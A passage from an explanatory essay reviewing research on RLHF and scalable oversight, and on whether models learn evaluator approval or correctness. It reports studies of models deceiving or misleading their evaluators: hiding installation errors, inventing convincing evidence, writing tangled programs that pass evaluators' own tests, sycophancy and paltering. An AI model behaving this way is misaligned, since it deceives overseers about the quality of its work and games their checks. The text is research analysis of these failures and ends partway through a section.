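$$G(y) = \sum_i \lambda_i(y)\, R_i \qquad\qquad G_{\text{rated}}(y) = \sum_i \varepsilon_i(y)\, R_i$$

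Both use the same values R, so the developer can work out R from the ratings and the evaluator's beliefs, then apply it to the real features to calculate the true value.

In a simplified version of one of their examples, two programs both work, but each contains a security flaw.

| | Works | Really has a flaw | Evaluator believes it has a flaw | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | Yes | Yes | No | 2 |
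| Program B | Yes | Yes | Yes | −3 |

Suppose an evaluator rates two programs that both work but have the same flaw. She misses the flaw in program A and rates it 2, so she values working code at 2. She notices the flaw in program B and rates it −3, so she must value the flaw at −5. Program A's true value is therefore 2 − 5 = −3, not 2. An ordinary reward model trained on both ratings might learn that flaws are bad only when evaluators notice them.

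The method fails without program B. If the evaluator never believes that a program has a flaw, her ratings are the same whatever value she places on flaws. Lang and Forré point out that a developer could then infer values that fit every rating perfectly but reward security flaws.

More generally, they show that the ratings determine the true values if the real features of each possible output are a weighted sum of the features that evaluators believed were present in the outputs they saw. Evaluators can make many mistakes as long as this holds, but they must have noticed each kind of flaw that matters in at least one output.

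The method also requires the developer to know a great deal. She needs to know:

- which features evaluators care about
- how strongly each feature is really present in any output, including outputs that no evaluator could judge
- what evaluators believed about each output they rated

The second of these seriously limits the theory when the aim is correctness. The developer of the contract summarizer already knows that leaving out the schedule on page 171 is bad, but she has no way to detect the omission, and the theory assumes that she has one. The theory is better suited to finding out how much people care about something than to finding out whether it has happened.

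Lang and Forré recognize that nobody could write all this down exactly. They show that a rough description of the evaluator is enough if it can express everything the exact one can and leaves no ambiguity about the true values. They suggest taking the features from the internal state of a very capable AI model. A second version of that model would stand in for the evaluator and miss whatever she misses. The developer would use the ratings to learn how much weight to give each part of the second model's internal state, then apply the same weights to the first model's.

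This would work only if the capable model represents the relevant facts in a form that such weights can pick out, which is close to what the optimistic case assumes. The second model must also misunderstand things the way the evaluator does. Lang and Forré suggest using an earlier, less capable version of the model, or adding an instruction to think like a typical human evaluator. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal, because a model told to think like a person might still internally represent what the person misses. For research, they suggest starting with tasks where evaluators go wrong only because they can't see something, so that the same model can stand in for them when given the same limited view.

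They didn't test the proposal. RLHF also poses a difficulty because it usually collects choices between outputs instead of ratings. Choices reveal ratings only up to an unknown constant, and with the internal states of ordinary language models, this uncertainty is enough to break the theory's guarantee.

Finding enough outputs in which evaluators noticed the flaw may be hardest for long contracts, because hurried evaluators might never notice that an output left out something like the schedule on page 171.

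## Experiments on what models learn from answers people can check

Christiano and colleagues' counterexamples show that a model could learn to predict approval even when all its training labels are correct, but they don't show how often real models do this. Researchers have tried to find out by training models on weak labels or labels for easy questions, then testing them on harder questions with known correct answers. Many of the results look encouraging, but a high score on the harder questions is evidence that a model learned to predict correctness only if a model that predicted approval would have scored lower on the same questions.

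Suppose a developer trains a model on an evaluator's verdicts about five-page contracts, then tests it on 100 summaries of 200-page contracts. If the evaluator would judge 95 of those summaries correctly, a model that perfectly tracks correctness scores 100% and a model that perfectly tracks the evaluator's approval scores 95%. Ordinary mistakes by either model could hide that difference. If the developer instead picks 100 summaries that the evaluator would misjudge, the same two models score 100% and 0%. So for each experiment, we need to know whether approval and correctness disagree on many of the hard items. We also need to know whose approval is meant, because a hurried reviewer may approve a summary that a lawyer would reject.

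### Weak supervisors and strong students

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, built such disagreements into their experiments by replacing the human evaluator with a small language model. The OpenAI researchers trained this small model, the supervisor, on gold labels, but it learned each task imperfectly. They then used its answers to new questions, mistakes included, as labels to train a larger model, the student. They also trained a copy of the larger model on gold labels to see how well it could do with perfect supervision. The models had the same general design as GPT-4 and spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute.

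The main measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

where each term is an accuracy on gold labels and the ceiling is the accuracy of the copy trained on gold labels. If the supervisor gets 60% right, the student 75% and the copy 90%, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that reproduced every answer of its supervisor would recover none of it.

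The researchers turned 22 language benchmarks into yes-or-no questions. On these, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was about as capable as GPT-2, a model from 2019. On chess puzzles, where the models had to find the best first move, students recovered almost nothing with the smallest supervisors but sometimes over 40% of the gap with supervisors close to their own size. The third task was to predict which of several chatbot answers people preferred, using the data OpenAI had collected to train ChatGPT's reward models, and students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

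On a yes-or-no task, a student can beat its supervisor only by disagreeing with it on questions the supervisor got wrong. The language results therefore rule out pure imitation, but the student could still be imitating its supervisor a good deal.

| | Supervisor right | Supervisor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Student agrees | 55 | 20 |
| Student disagrees | 5 | 20 |

This student answers 75 questions correctly, agreeing with a correct supervisor on 55 and disagreeing with a mistaken one on 20. If the ceiling is 90%, it has recovered half the gap between its supervisor's accuracy and the ceiling, even though it repeats half of its supervisor's mistakes.

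Burns and colleagues found that students did repeat some of their supervisors' mistakes. On all three tasks, agreement between student and supervisor was high, and it was frequently higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which is possible only if the two share some errors. A few shared errors would be expected anyway, because some questions are hard for both models. But when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell, even before training had used every label once, which suggests that it learned the task first and the supervisor's errors later. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding that moment requires gold labels.

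Two other results are more favourable. Larger students repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn them. And the researchers found a simple way to reduce imitation further, which was to train the student partly on its own opinions:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), \hat f(x)\big)$$

Here f(x) is the student's prediction, f_w(x) is the supervisor's label and f̂(x) is the student's own prediction rounded to yes or no. CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of how far a prediction is from its target. The weight α rises during training, to 0.75 for the largest students, so the loss penalizes a student less for confidently disagreeing with its supervisor. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this method raised the median share of the gap recovered on the language tasks from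 about 25% to nearly 80%.

The method depends on knowing roughly what share of the right answers are "yes", which a developer may not know. The researchers rounded the predictions so that half of each batch came out as "yes", which suited their datasets because about half the right answers were "yes". For contract summaries, nobody would know in advance what share was correct.

The gold labels for chatbot answers are themselves human preferences, so the result for that task can't show whether models learn approval or correctness, even though it looks the most relevant to RLHF. A student that recovered the whole gap would have learned to predict human approval very well. The low figure means that a strong model has trouble working out human preferences from a weak model's imitation of them.

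### Errors that are easy to copy

If a student model's success depends on not copying its supervisor's errors, then it also depends on how easy those errors are to copy. Burns and colleagues tested this by creating different kinds of artificial errors.

The researchers used a language model to turn each of a set of science questions into a long list of numbers, the model's internal representation of the question. The student, a simple classifier, received the whole list, while the supervisor received only the first part. The student could therefore reproduce the supervisor's answers exactly. It nearly did, and was hardly more accurate than the supervisor. The researchers then replaced the supervisor's labels with gold labels and flipped enough of these at random to make them as inaccurate as the supervisor's. This time the student became much more accurate than its labels. When the researchers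 added random flips to the labels of a supervisor that was easy to copy, the student ended up about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips. It had averaged out the random errors and learned the predictable ones, as we would expect from the example of the thousand labels.

They also made copying the supervisor trivial on the real language tasks by adding a sentence to each question that said whether the supervisor thought the answer was correct. The student then recovered an average of 0.2% of the gap, compared with about 20% without the sentence. Training the student partly on its own opinions helped a little on some tasks but recovered only about 5% on average, compared with about 80% before.

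Pretraining on human text gives a language model far more practice at predicting people's mistakes than a smaller model's mistakes. Burns and colleagues warn that human errors may therefore be easier to imitate than the errors in their experiments, which would make their main results too optimistic. The added sentence is an extreme case of this, since no evaluator writes her verdict into the question. Human errors probably fall somewhere between the two cases in how easy they are to imitate, but we can't determine where from these experiments. As one check, the researchers propose having third graders, who are about eight years old, supervise the strongest available models.

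Their second worry is that the students may have seen the answers before. Simple science questions like those in the benchmarks probably appear in GPT-4's pretraining text in some form, so a few weak labels might be enough to bring out an answer already written there. To test a case without this advantage, they used AlexNet, an early image-recognition model, to supervise a classifier built on a newer model that had learned from images without any labels. AlexNet classified 56.6% of the images correctly, the student 64.2%, and the same student trained on gold labels 74.9%, so weak supervision recovered 41.5% of the gap between AlexNet and the student trained on gold labels. Weak labels can therefore bring out something that was never stated in a model's pretraining data. But AlexNet's mistakes don't resemble human mistakes any more than GPT-2's do, so this experiment doesn't address the worry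 about imitation.

A model that copies some of its supervisor's mistakes may still hold the right answer internally in an accessible form. On a subset of the language tasks, the researchers used gold labels to train a simple classifier on the student's internal state. The classifier was right 72% of the time before the student was trained on weak labels and 78% afterwards, so training on flawed labels had made the correct answer easier to read from the student's internal state. But training the classifier requires gold labels, which the developer doesn't have for a hard-to-check task.

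### Training on easy questions alone

A developer can avoid copied errors by labelling only questions that people can answer reliably and relying on easy-to-hard generalization for the rest.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested this with open models such as Llama 2 on school and college science questions, trivia and mathematical word problems. They measured difficulty in seven ways, including school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps. They then trained models on easy examples, in some cases just by putting eight or ten of them in the prompt and in others by using 160, and tested them on hard ones. Their measure compares three accuracies on the hard questions:

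$$\text{supervision gap recovered} = \frac{\text{easy} - \text{untrained}}{\text{hard} - \text{untrained}}$$

Models trained on hard questions answered hard test questions more accurately than models given no examples. Training on easy questions usually produced between 70% and 100% of that improvement. The share fell as the difference in difficulty between the training and test questions grew. On college science questions, eighth-grade examples produced 74% of the improvement and third-grade examples produced 57%.

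This measure compares training on easy labels with training on hard labels, so it can be high even when most of the answers are poor. If a model gets 40% of the hard questions right untrained, 47% after training on easy questions and 50% after training on hard ones, training on easy questions has recovered 70% of the gap, but the resulting model still gets more than half of the hard questions wrong.

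Ten third-grade questions can't teach a model college physics, so the models must already have learned a good deal of it. Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples encourage a model to answer from an internal representation of what is true, which would apply at any level of difficulty. This is the optimistic case from the last section. They also tested whether the examples only show the model what format to answer in. Trivially simple examples in the right format gave different results from real questions, so format can't be the full explanation.

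Whether approval and correctness differ on these hard questions depends on the evaluator. Someone who knows only third-grade science would misjudge many college questions, and a model that had learned to predict her verdicts would probably have done worse than these models did. But experts wrote the answer key for every test question, so a model that predicts what experts would say would score as well as one that tracks correctness. The experiment therefore gives some evidence against the models having learned to predict a non-expert's verdicts, but none against their having learned to predict an expert's. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that they could test only questions people have labelled reliably, and that their results may not extend to questions nobody can label, such as unsolved scientific problems. They also couldn't check whether the test questions were in the models' pretraining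 data.

Results were less encouraging in chess, where Burns and colleagues trained models on up to 50,000 easy puzzles with gold labels. The models improved on puzzles somewhat harder than those they trained on, but on puzzles rated above 2,000, which challenge strong club players, they did no better than before training and sometimes slightly worse. With so many examples, they may have learned habits that suit easy puzzles, such as playing the most forcing move. Perfect labels on easy items are therefore not always enough to improve performance on hard ones. The training did not involve any evaluator's approval, so imitating people does not explain this failure.

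Labels for easy questions can be the better choice for training when labels for hard questions are poor. In one of Hase and colleagues' comparisons, a model did better on college questions after training on high-school questions with 10% of the labels wrong than after training on college questions with 20% wrong. They varied how many labels were wrong but not the kind of mistake. If evaluators' mistakes on hard questions are predictable, the advantage of using easy questions should be larger, because a model trained on the hard ones would learn the mistakes.

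### What a guarantee would have to assume

These experiments show how particular models behaved on particular questions. We can't guarantee that a model will be right about inputs its supervisor never labelled unless we assume something that connects those inputs to the labelled ones, because the training data is compatible with any behaviour on the unlabelled inputs.

One such assumption uses pairs. Suppose that for every summary of a long contract there is a summary of a short one with the same right verdict, and that the trained model is right about 95% of the short ones. Suppose also that it gives the two summaries in a pair different verdicts at most 4% of the time. It can be wrong about the long summary only if it was wrong about the short one or if its verdict changed. So it must be right about at least

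$$100\% - 5\% - 4\% = 91\%$$

of the long summaries, although nobody labelled any of them.

The second condition is harder to meet. A model that tracks approval would reject a summary of a short contract that leaves out an important clause but approve a summary of a long contract with the same omission, so its verdict changes in the pairs that matter most. Assuming that verdicts rarely change therefore means assuming that the model hasn't learned to track approval, at least where approval and correctness often differ.

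However, a developer can test this condition without any gold labels for long contracts. She could take a short contract with a summary she knows is wrong and add 195 pages of routine clauses that don't affect whether the summary is right. The summary is still wrong, so if a model changes its verdict, she can tell it has made a mistake. This works only for flaws she can think of and plant, and a model might treat padded contracts differently from real long contracts.

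A guarantee that the student will correct its supervisor's mistakes needs a similar assumption. Each wrongly labelled item must resemble many correctly labelled ones, so that the student can't fit the wrong label without getting some of the others wrong. Random errors meet this condition because similar items mostly have the right label. Predictable errors like those in the thousand-label example don't, because the wrongly labelled summaries resemble each other. Burns and colleagues' two sets of manufactured errors differ in this way.

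### Labels from the model itself

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) used no labels in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. They reasoned that if a pretrained model already represents what is correct, a developer might be able to bring this out without any input from an evaluator.

Their method starts with a collection of claims, such as proposed solutions to mathematics problems, and searches for a way to label each one true or false that the model finds coherent. It scores a set of labels by

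$$U = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labelled claims}) - \text{contradictions}$$

The sum is high when the pretrained model can predict each label from the others, which suggests that the labels all express one concept. The model could also predict every label if they were all "true", so the score subtracts a point for each contradiction, such as two different answers to the same problem both marked correct. The search begins with eight random labels, then adds or revises one label at a time. It keeps every change that raises the score and, mostly early on, a few that lower it. The researchers then train the model on the labels it produced.

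| Task | Accuracy with the model's own labels | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Is this mathematics solution correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% with gold labels |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% with gold labels |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% with gold labels |
| Which chatbot answer is better? (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5% with human labels |

Five annotators who tried the blog task got only 60% of 100 pairs right. The researchers chose this task because models are far better at it than people, not to build a better tool for guessing an author's gender. Since human judgement is wrong on about 40% of these pairs, the test can distinguish a model that answers as people would from one that answers correctly. A model that reproduced the annotators' answers would have scored 60%, so one that scores 80% must have correctly answered at least half of the pairs they got wrong.

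But the method did not use the annotators' answers, so there was little reason to expect it to reproduce them. To learn what happens when a developer trains on human judgement, we would need to train a model on the annotators' labels. Wen and colleagues did put such labels in the prompt, and the model did clearly worse than with its own labels. However, the human labels were right only 53.8% of the time, and labels so close to chance would be of little use to any learner.

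TruthfulQA is also informative because it covers common misconceptions, where popular belief differs from the truth. If popular belief were the more natural way for a pretrained model to sort the answers, the model should have scored badly, but the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 scored nearly as well as it did with gold labels. This result gives the optimistic case only limited support, because people have debunked these misconceptions in public many times and the benchmark has been public since 2021. The researchers could not inspect Llama's pretraining data to see whether it contained the answers.

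The method finds only concepts that are already prominent in the model. The researchers showed this with a deliberately impossible test, in which they defined the better poem in each pair as the one that mentioned the sun. Nothing about the task pointed to the sun, and the method did no better than chance. "A correct summary of a 200-page contract" might also be less prominent in a model than "a summary that reads like a good one", and the method could then produce a coherent set of labels for the wrong concept.

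They also tried the approach on a larger scale, using it to train a reward model from 5,000 comparisons and then training a version of Claude 4 Sonnet against that reward model. On average, the resulting assistant matched one trained with Anthropic's own human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. However, these scores came from another reward model, which Anthropic uses in production, so they measure predicted approval. The gold labels for the chatbot comparisons in the table are similarly limited because they are majority votes by four people.

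### Reward models that favour familiar text

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, looked for cases where a reward model might do well on new tasks for the wrong reason. They built 69 *distribution shifts*, each with one kind of example for training and another for testing. In each example, the reward model chose which of two responses followed an instruction better, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

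Some reward models were tested on tasks very different from those they were trained on. One based on LLaMA-30B, trained only on Python programming tasks, chose the better answer to questions about US history 84% of the time. Another, trained on easy visual puzzles, scored 75% on much harder ones. Taken alone, these figures suggest that the models had learned something as general as "prefer the response that does what the instruction asks".

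Other shifts tested for particular mistakes. In a simplified version of one example, the instruction is to name an animal that barks without answering in capitals, although an answer in capitals would earn $100. The right choice is obviously the answer that isn't in capitals. Yet reward models trained on ordinary instructions often failed when an instruction mentioned a reward for answering incorrectly. They seemed to prefer the answer a person on the internet might give if offered $100.

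Clymer and colleagues traced part of this to a preference for text with low *perplexity*, meaning text to which a language model assigns high probability. A correct statement about US history usually has lower perplexity than a false one because people have written it down more often. A reward model that favors low-perplexity text will therefore do well on history without assessing whether the answer follows the instruction. The 84% figure is accurate, but it is weaker evidence of what the model learned than it seems.

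These examples don't separate approval from correctness, because a person could easily judge most of them. A student who checked samples from seven of the researchers' datasets agreed with the labels 93.8% of the time on average. An evaluator would have rejected the shouted answer, so a model that preferred it was tracking neither human approval nor correctness. Preference for familiar text is a third rule that fits ordinary training data well. It also makes the favourable results harder to interpret, because a model trained on easy labels could do equally well on a hard benchmark with well-known answers by tracking correctness or by preferring familiar text.

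The researchers collected the 15 most difficult shifts into a benchmark. Several techniques that use the model's internal representations outperformed ordinary fine-tuning, but their accuracy was still near or below chance on six of the 15 shifts. The LLaMA models in these tests are several generations old. Newer models may get the $100 example right, but that alone wouldn't show whether they still favor familiar text in less obvious cases.

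### Features more prominent than truth

By 2026 researchers had many methods for getting correct answers from a model using labels only for easy questions, or no labels at all. One motive for these methods is that human labels can do harm. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) cites Wang and colleagues (2025) for the claim that fine-tuning on mistaken human supervision can leave a model worse than it was before. Most of the methods did well on standard benchmarks, but the paper argues that those benchmarks were too easy. Real tasks, unlike most benchmarks, may contain features that are more prominent to the model than truth, may have very few examples of one kind, and may include questions with no definite answer.

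The researchers tested two kinds of method on Llama 3.1 models: prompts and *probes*, which are simple classifiers that read an answer from the model's internal state. In one prompting method, the model labels examples repeatedly, using its own earlier labels as a guide. This takes less compute than the related search by Wen and colleagues, which the study did not run. One unsupervised probe looks for a direction in the internal state along which a claim and its opposite receive confident, opposite scores. The researchers trained another, the easy-to-hard probe, on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applied it to much harder tasks.

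To test for sycophancy, the researchers gave the model math problems with one right and one wrong solution, and added a sentence saying that a professor agreed with the answer in one of the solutions, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy by more than 10 percentage points for most methods. Unusual punctuation in one of the solutions lowered it by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than 2.

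In half of these problems the professor endorses the wrong solution, so the test separates correctness from the opinion of an apparent authority. We can roughly estimate the professor's influence. Suppose a method is right 80% of the time without the added sentence, and with it follows the professor on a share *q* of the problems and works as before on the rest. Its accuracy is then 0.5*q* + 0.8(1 − *q*), so a drop of 10 points means that it follows the professor on a third of the problems. The methods were trained with either no labels or labels about the sizes of numbers, so the professor's influence must come from what was already prominent in the pretrained model.

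The result was starker in the political test, which used statements from a fact-checking website with uncorrelated labels for accuracy and political leaning. When the question was whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched the political labels better than the accuracy labels, as they should. When the question was whether the statement was factually correct, nearly every method's answers still matched the political labels better, so a developer who used one of these methods to detect lies would unknowingly have been detecting political leaning. The only exceptions were methods that combined many probes.

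Political leaning is different from evaluators' approval, but it could cause systematic errors in approval if evaluators more readily accept claims from their own side. The test also suggests a possible weakness in methods that reinforce a model's own confident opinions, as Burns and colleagues' best method does. If the most natural distinction for a model isn't truth, reinforcing its confidence could strengthen the wrong distinction. This remains a conjecture, because Canavan and colleagues did not test that method or any other that fine-tunes the model.

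**Rare failures.** A developer who wants to detect malicious code will have mostly harmless examples. The researchers used sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran a dummy piece of malware. Each method's score was how often it rated a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method that used them scored above 0.75. The easy-to-hard probe, which instead used labels about the sizes of numbers, scored 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 on the 8-billion one. An imbalance in the training data did not always hurt. On mathematics, some probes did about as well when every training solution was wrong as when half were, but much worse when every solution was right.

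The researchers also mixed mathematics solutions with statements of political values, which are neither correct nor incorrect. A good method would give the mathematics solutions very high or very low scores and put the political statements in the middle. The researchers calculated how much of the total variation in scores came from the mathematics. This share would be 50% if a method treated both kinds of claim alike and close to 100% if it behaved ideally. No method reached 60%. Some of the low figures occurred because methods had learned to tell mathematics from politics, which is easy when the two look so different, rather than because the methods were overconfident.

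Canavan and colleagues hoped two approaches would do better. The first combined easy labels with an unsupervised method, which would find the prominent concepts in the hard task while the easy labels excluded the irrelevant ones. The second found many candidate concepts and combined them by voting, in case the most prominent one isn't truth. Both helped in some cases, and voting among probes produced the exceptions in the political test, but neither worked reliably across the three challenges.

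On a task that people can't check, a developer would have no gold labels for detecting any of these failures. A probe that tracked political leaning would still give confident and consistent answers, and it could have passed every standard mathematics benchmark before being used on that task.

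## What happens when a model is trained to win approval

In RLHF, the evaluator's judgements provide labels and also affect which outputs she judges next, because training makes the model produce more of the kinds she approves. According to the fourth premise, this can widen the gap between approval and correctness even if evaluators judge just as well as before.

### Three rounds of selection

Suppose 30% of a model's contract summaries are correct, 20% are wrong but convincing, like the one that omits page 171, and 50% are plainly wrong. Evaluators approve 70% of the correct summaries, 90% of the convincing errors and 10% of the plain errors. Each round of training multiplies each kind's share by its approval rate, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. In the first round, the products are 30 × 0.7 = 21, 20 × 0.9 = 18 and 50 × 0.1 = 5. Their total is 44, so 21/44, or 48%, of the new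 summaries are correct.

| | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 30% | 48% | 47% | 41% |
| Wrong but convincing | 20% | 41% | 52% | 59% |
| Plainly wrong | 50% | 11% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Approved | 44% | 71% | 79% | 82% |
| False positive rate | 33% | 73% | 88% | 90% |

Approval rises in every round. Correctness first gains 18 points, because the plain errors nearly disappear, and then falls. It is back just under 30% after five rounds, and after ten it has dropped to 11%, while approval has reached 88%. A developer who watched only the approval rate would have no reason to stop after the first round.

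A kind of summary becomes more common only if evaluators approve it more often than the average summary. Evaluators approve 70% of correct summaries, well above the initial average of 44%. After one round of training the average is 71%, so correct summaries start to become less common. The false positive rate more than doubles in that round, even though evaluators approve each kind of summary at the same rate as before, because few of the plain errors they were good at catching remain.

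The outcome depends on the approval rates. If evaluators approved 60% of the convincing errors instead of 90%, correct summaries would have the highest approval rate and would eventually replace both kinds of error. So the premise holds only if the model can produce a kind of wrong output that evaluators approve more often than correct outputs.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general form of this. Recall that RLHF maximizes a reward *r* minus a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the starting model. If the model could take on any mix of outputs, the best mix would multiply the starting probability of each output by e^(r/β) and rescale. For any property *g* of an output, such as being correct (1) or not (0), the change from training is then

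$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{trained}}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g] = \frac{\text{Cov}_{\text{base}}\left(g,\, e^{r/\beta}\right)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[e^{r/\beta}\right]}$$

If *r* is the logarithm of the approval rate, β = 1 gives the first round in the table and β = 1/3 gives the third. For the first round, the covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 − 0.3 × 0.44 = 0.078, and dividing by 0.44 gives the gain of 18 points. A weaker penalty gives more weight to the outputs with the very highest rewards, which is why a property can become more common under light training and rarer under heavy training.

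The paper applies the theorem to models that agree with a user's mistake. The researchers took factual questions, added a wrong belief ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure"), and had a model write 64 answers that agreed and 64 that corrected the user. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers produced more agreement with the mistake on the prompts where agreement scored higher, and less on the others.

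This is good evidence for the mechanism, since the same procedure made answers better or worse depending on the direction of the reward's bias. But no people judged the selected answers, and anyone could have looked up the facts. Shapira and colleagues also derive a remedy, which subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief. Developers can apply it only if they know which beliefs are false, and on hard-to-check tasks they often don't.

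### Rewarding how things look

The selection example takes the approval rates as given. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, derive them from what an evaluator can see. Let *s* be everything that happened while an AI system did a task, G(s) its true value, and O(s) the part that the evaluator observes. She considers what might have happened, gives each possibility *s′* a probability B(s′ | O(s)), and judges by the average value:

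$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B\big(s' \mid O(s)\big)\, G(s')$$

J is the average of G over everything a policy does, and J_obs is the average of G_obs. The paper proves that with unlimited comparisons, RLHF favours the policy that maximizes J_obs, which is the policy whose work looks best to the evaluator.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs software and the evaluator reads only the log. The agent can skip a difficult package, try to install it normally, or try with a setting that hides error messages. The numbers here are made up for illustration. Installation succeeds half the time. Success is worth 4, skipping 0, a visible failure −2, and a hidden failure −3 because it is harder to fix. If the log doesn't mention the package, the evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent hid a failure and an 80% chance that it skipped the package, so the evaluator's expected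 value is −0.6.

| | True value | How it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the package | 0 | −0.6 |
| Install, errors visible | 1 | 1 |
| Install, errors hidden | 0.5 | 1.7 |

Training favours hiding errors because that looks best to the evaluator, even though showing them is the best policy. A more suspicious evaluator would prevent this. If she thought that seeing no errors meant a hidden failure more than two thirds of the time, hiding errors would look worse to her than showing them.

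Lang and colleagues define two errors. The overestimation error E⁺ is the average amount by which work looks better than it is, counting work that doesn't as zero. The underestimation error E⁻ is the same for work that looks worse than it is. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if its E⁺ and J_obs are both higher than a reference policy's. It shows *overjustification* if its E⁻ and J are both lower, so the evaluator underestimates the work less, but the work itself is worse.

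Their theorem compares the truly best policy with the one that RLHF favours. If each falls short of the best by the other's standard, the RLHF policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is short. For any policy,

$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = E^{+} - E^{-}$$

The RLHF policy looks better than the best policy but is worse, so the left side is larger for the RLHF policy. The right side must then be larger too, which requires a higher E⁺ or a lower E⁻. In the example, hiding errors looks 1.2 better than it is, and all of that difference is overestimation.

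Overjustification makes the output less useful in order to win approval, but it doesn't give the evaluator a false belief. In the paper's second example, a package installs silently when all goes well, and an evaluator who distrusts silence pushes the agent to produce long logs that nobody wants to read. A contract summarizer might use half a page to list the clauses it consulted. The evaluator would rightly trust the summary more, but the reader would learn less about the contract.

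A non-strategic learner can meet both definitions, despite the word "deceptive". The theorem doesn't give the size of either effect, and it relies on simplifying assumptions: the same events always produce the same observations, the evaluator weighs possibilities consistently apart from some randomness in her choices, and she doesn't know in advance how the policy behaves. If she knew that exactly and reasoned perfectly, the policy's apparent value would match its true value on average, because she would know how often silence meant failure.

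The researchers tested the theory only on these toy problems, with a simulated evaluator. Ordinary RLHF found the best policy in none of the four test cases, while a version that took the evaluator's beliefs into account found it in three. Lang and Forré later proposed taking the evaluator's beliefs into account on harder tasks.

### People judging trained models

Wen and colleagues measured the change on real people, using two tasks. Their study is still the most direct test of the fourth premise discussed here. In the first task, from the QuALITY dataset, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), chose between the right answer to a question and the most tempting wrong one, and argued for its choice. In the second, from the APPS benchmark, a model wrote a Python program to solve an algorithmic problem. The models were Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder, both small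 open models with 7 billion parameters.

The researchers trained the question-answering model against two reward models. One had learned from people's verdicts on answers and arguments of this kind, and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model for them. In a pilot study, people mostly relied on simple tests of their own, about 2.4 per program, so the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. This rule predicted a person's verdict nearly as well as another person's verdict did (a correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.63), and better than correctness did (0.49).

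The evaluators were 35 people hired to judge answers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and 10 students with Python experience hired to judge programs. Both groups had passed a trial round that removed careless workers and people who blindly agreed with the model. They had three minutes to judge an answer, with the passage in front of them, and ten to judge a program, which they could run on their own tests. They earned more for correct verdicts. Each comparison used 250 questions, with outputs from the model before and after training. Evaluators didn't know which version had written an output, and none saw the same question twice.

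| | Answers, task-specific reward | Answers, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Wrong verdicts, before → after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate, before → after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three comparisons. The false positive rate rose by 24.1 points for answers with the task-specific reward and by 18.3 points for programs. This rate covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the rise can't come from the trained model failing on harder questions. Each comparison had roughly 100 such questions, which gives each rise a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so the effect is unlikely to be chance but its size is uncertain.

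The evaluators used their full three minutes on answers from both versions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they were not being lazy with the trained models. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of the evaluators, depending on the comparison, which means the result did not come from a few gullible people.

Before training, the question-answering model often argued for both options or invented evidence that made no sense. After training, it invented more convincing evidence, including statistics that one evaluator cited as the reason for approving. Programs written after training used fewer helper functions and had more tangled logic, so evaluators gave up reading them and relied on tests, which the programs often passed. In one pair, the program written after training passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the one written before, but only the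 later program passed every test the evaluator wrote.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a related shift in an assistant that gave advice in a marketplace. Before RLHF, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements) were about equally harmful to the decisions that followed. After RLHF, paltering became more harmful, while vague wording misled less. The contract summary that omits page 171 can also mislead with true statements.

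As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained on true correctness instead of imitated approval. Correctness went up, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with imitated approval. This suggests that the flawed reward was the cause, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

### What the reward model could see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and cast doubt on part of this evidence. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR 2026), they argue that the setup was unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking. They found two problems in the question-answering experiments.

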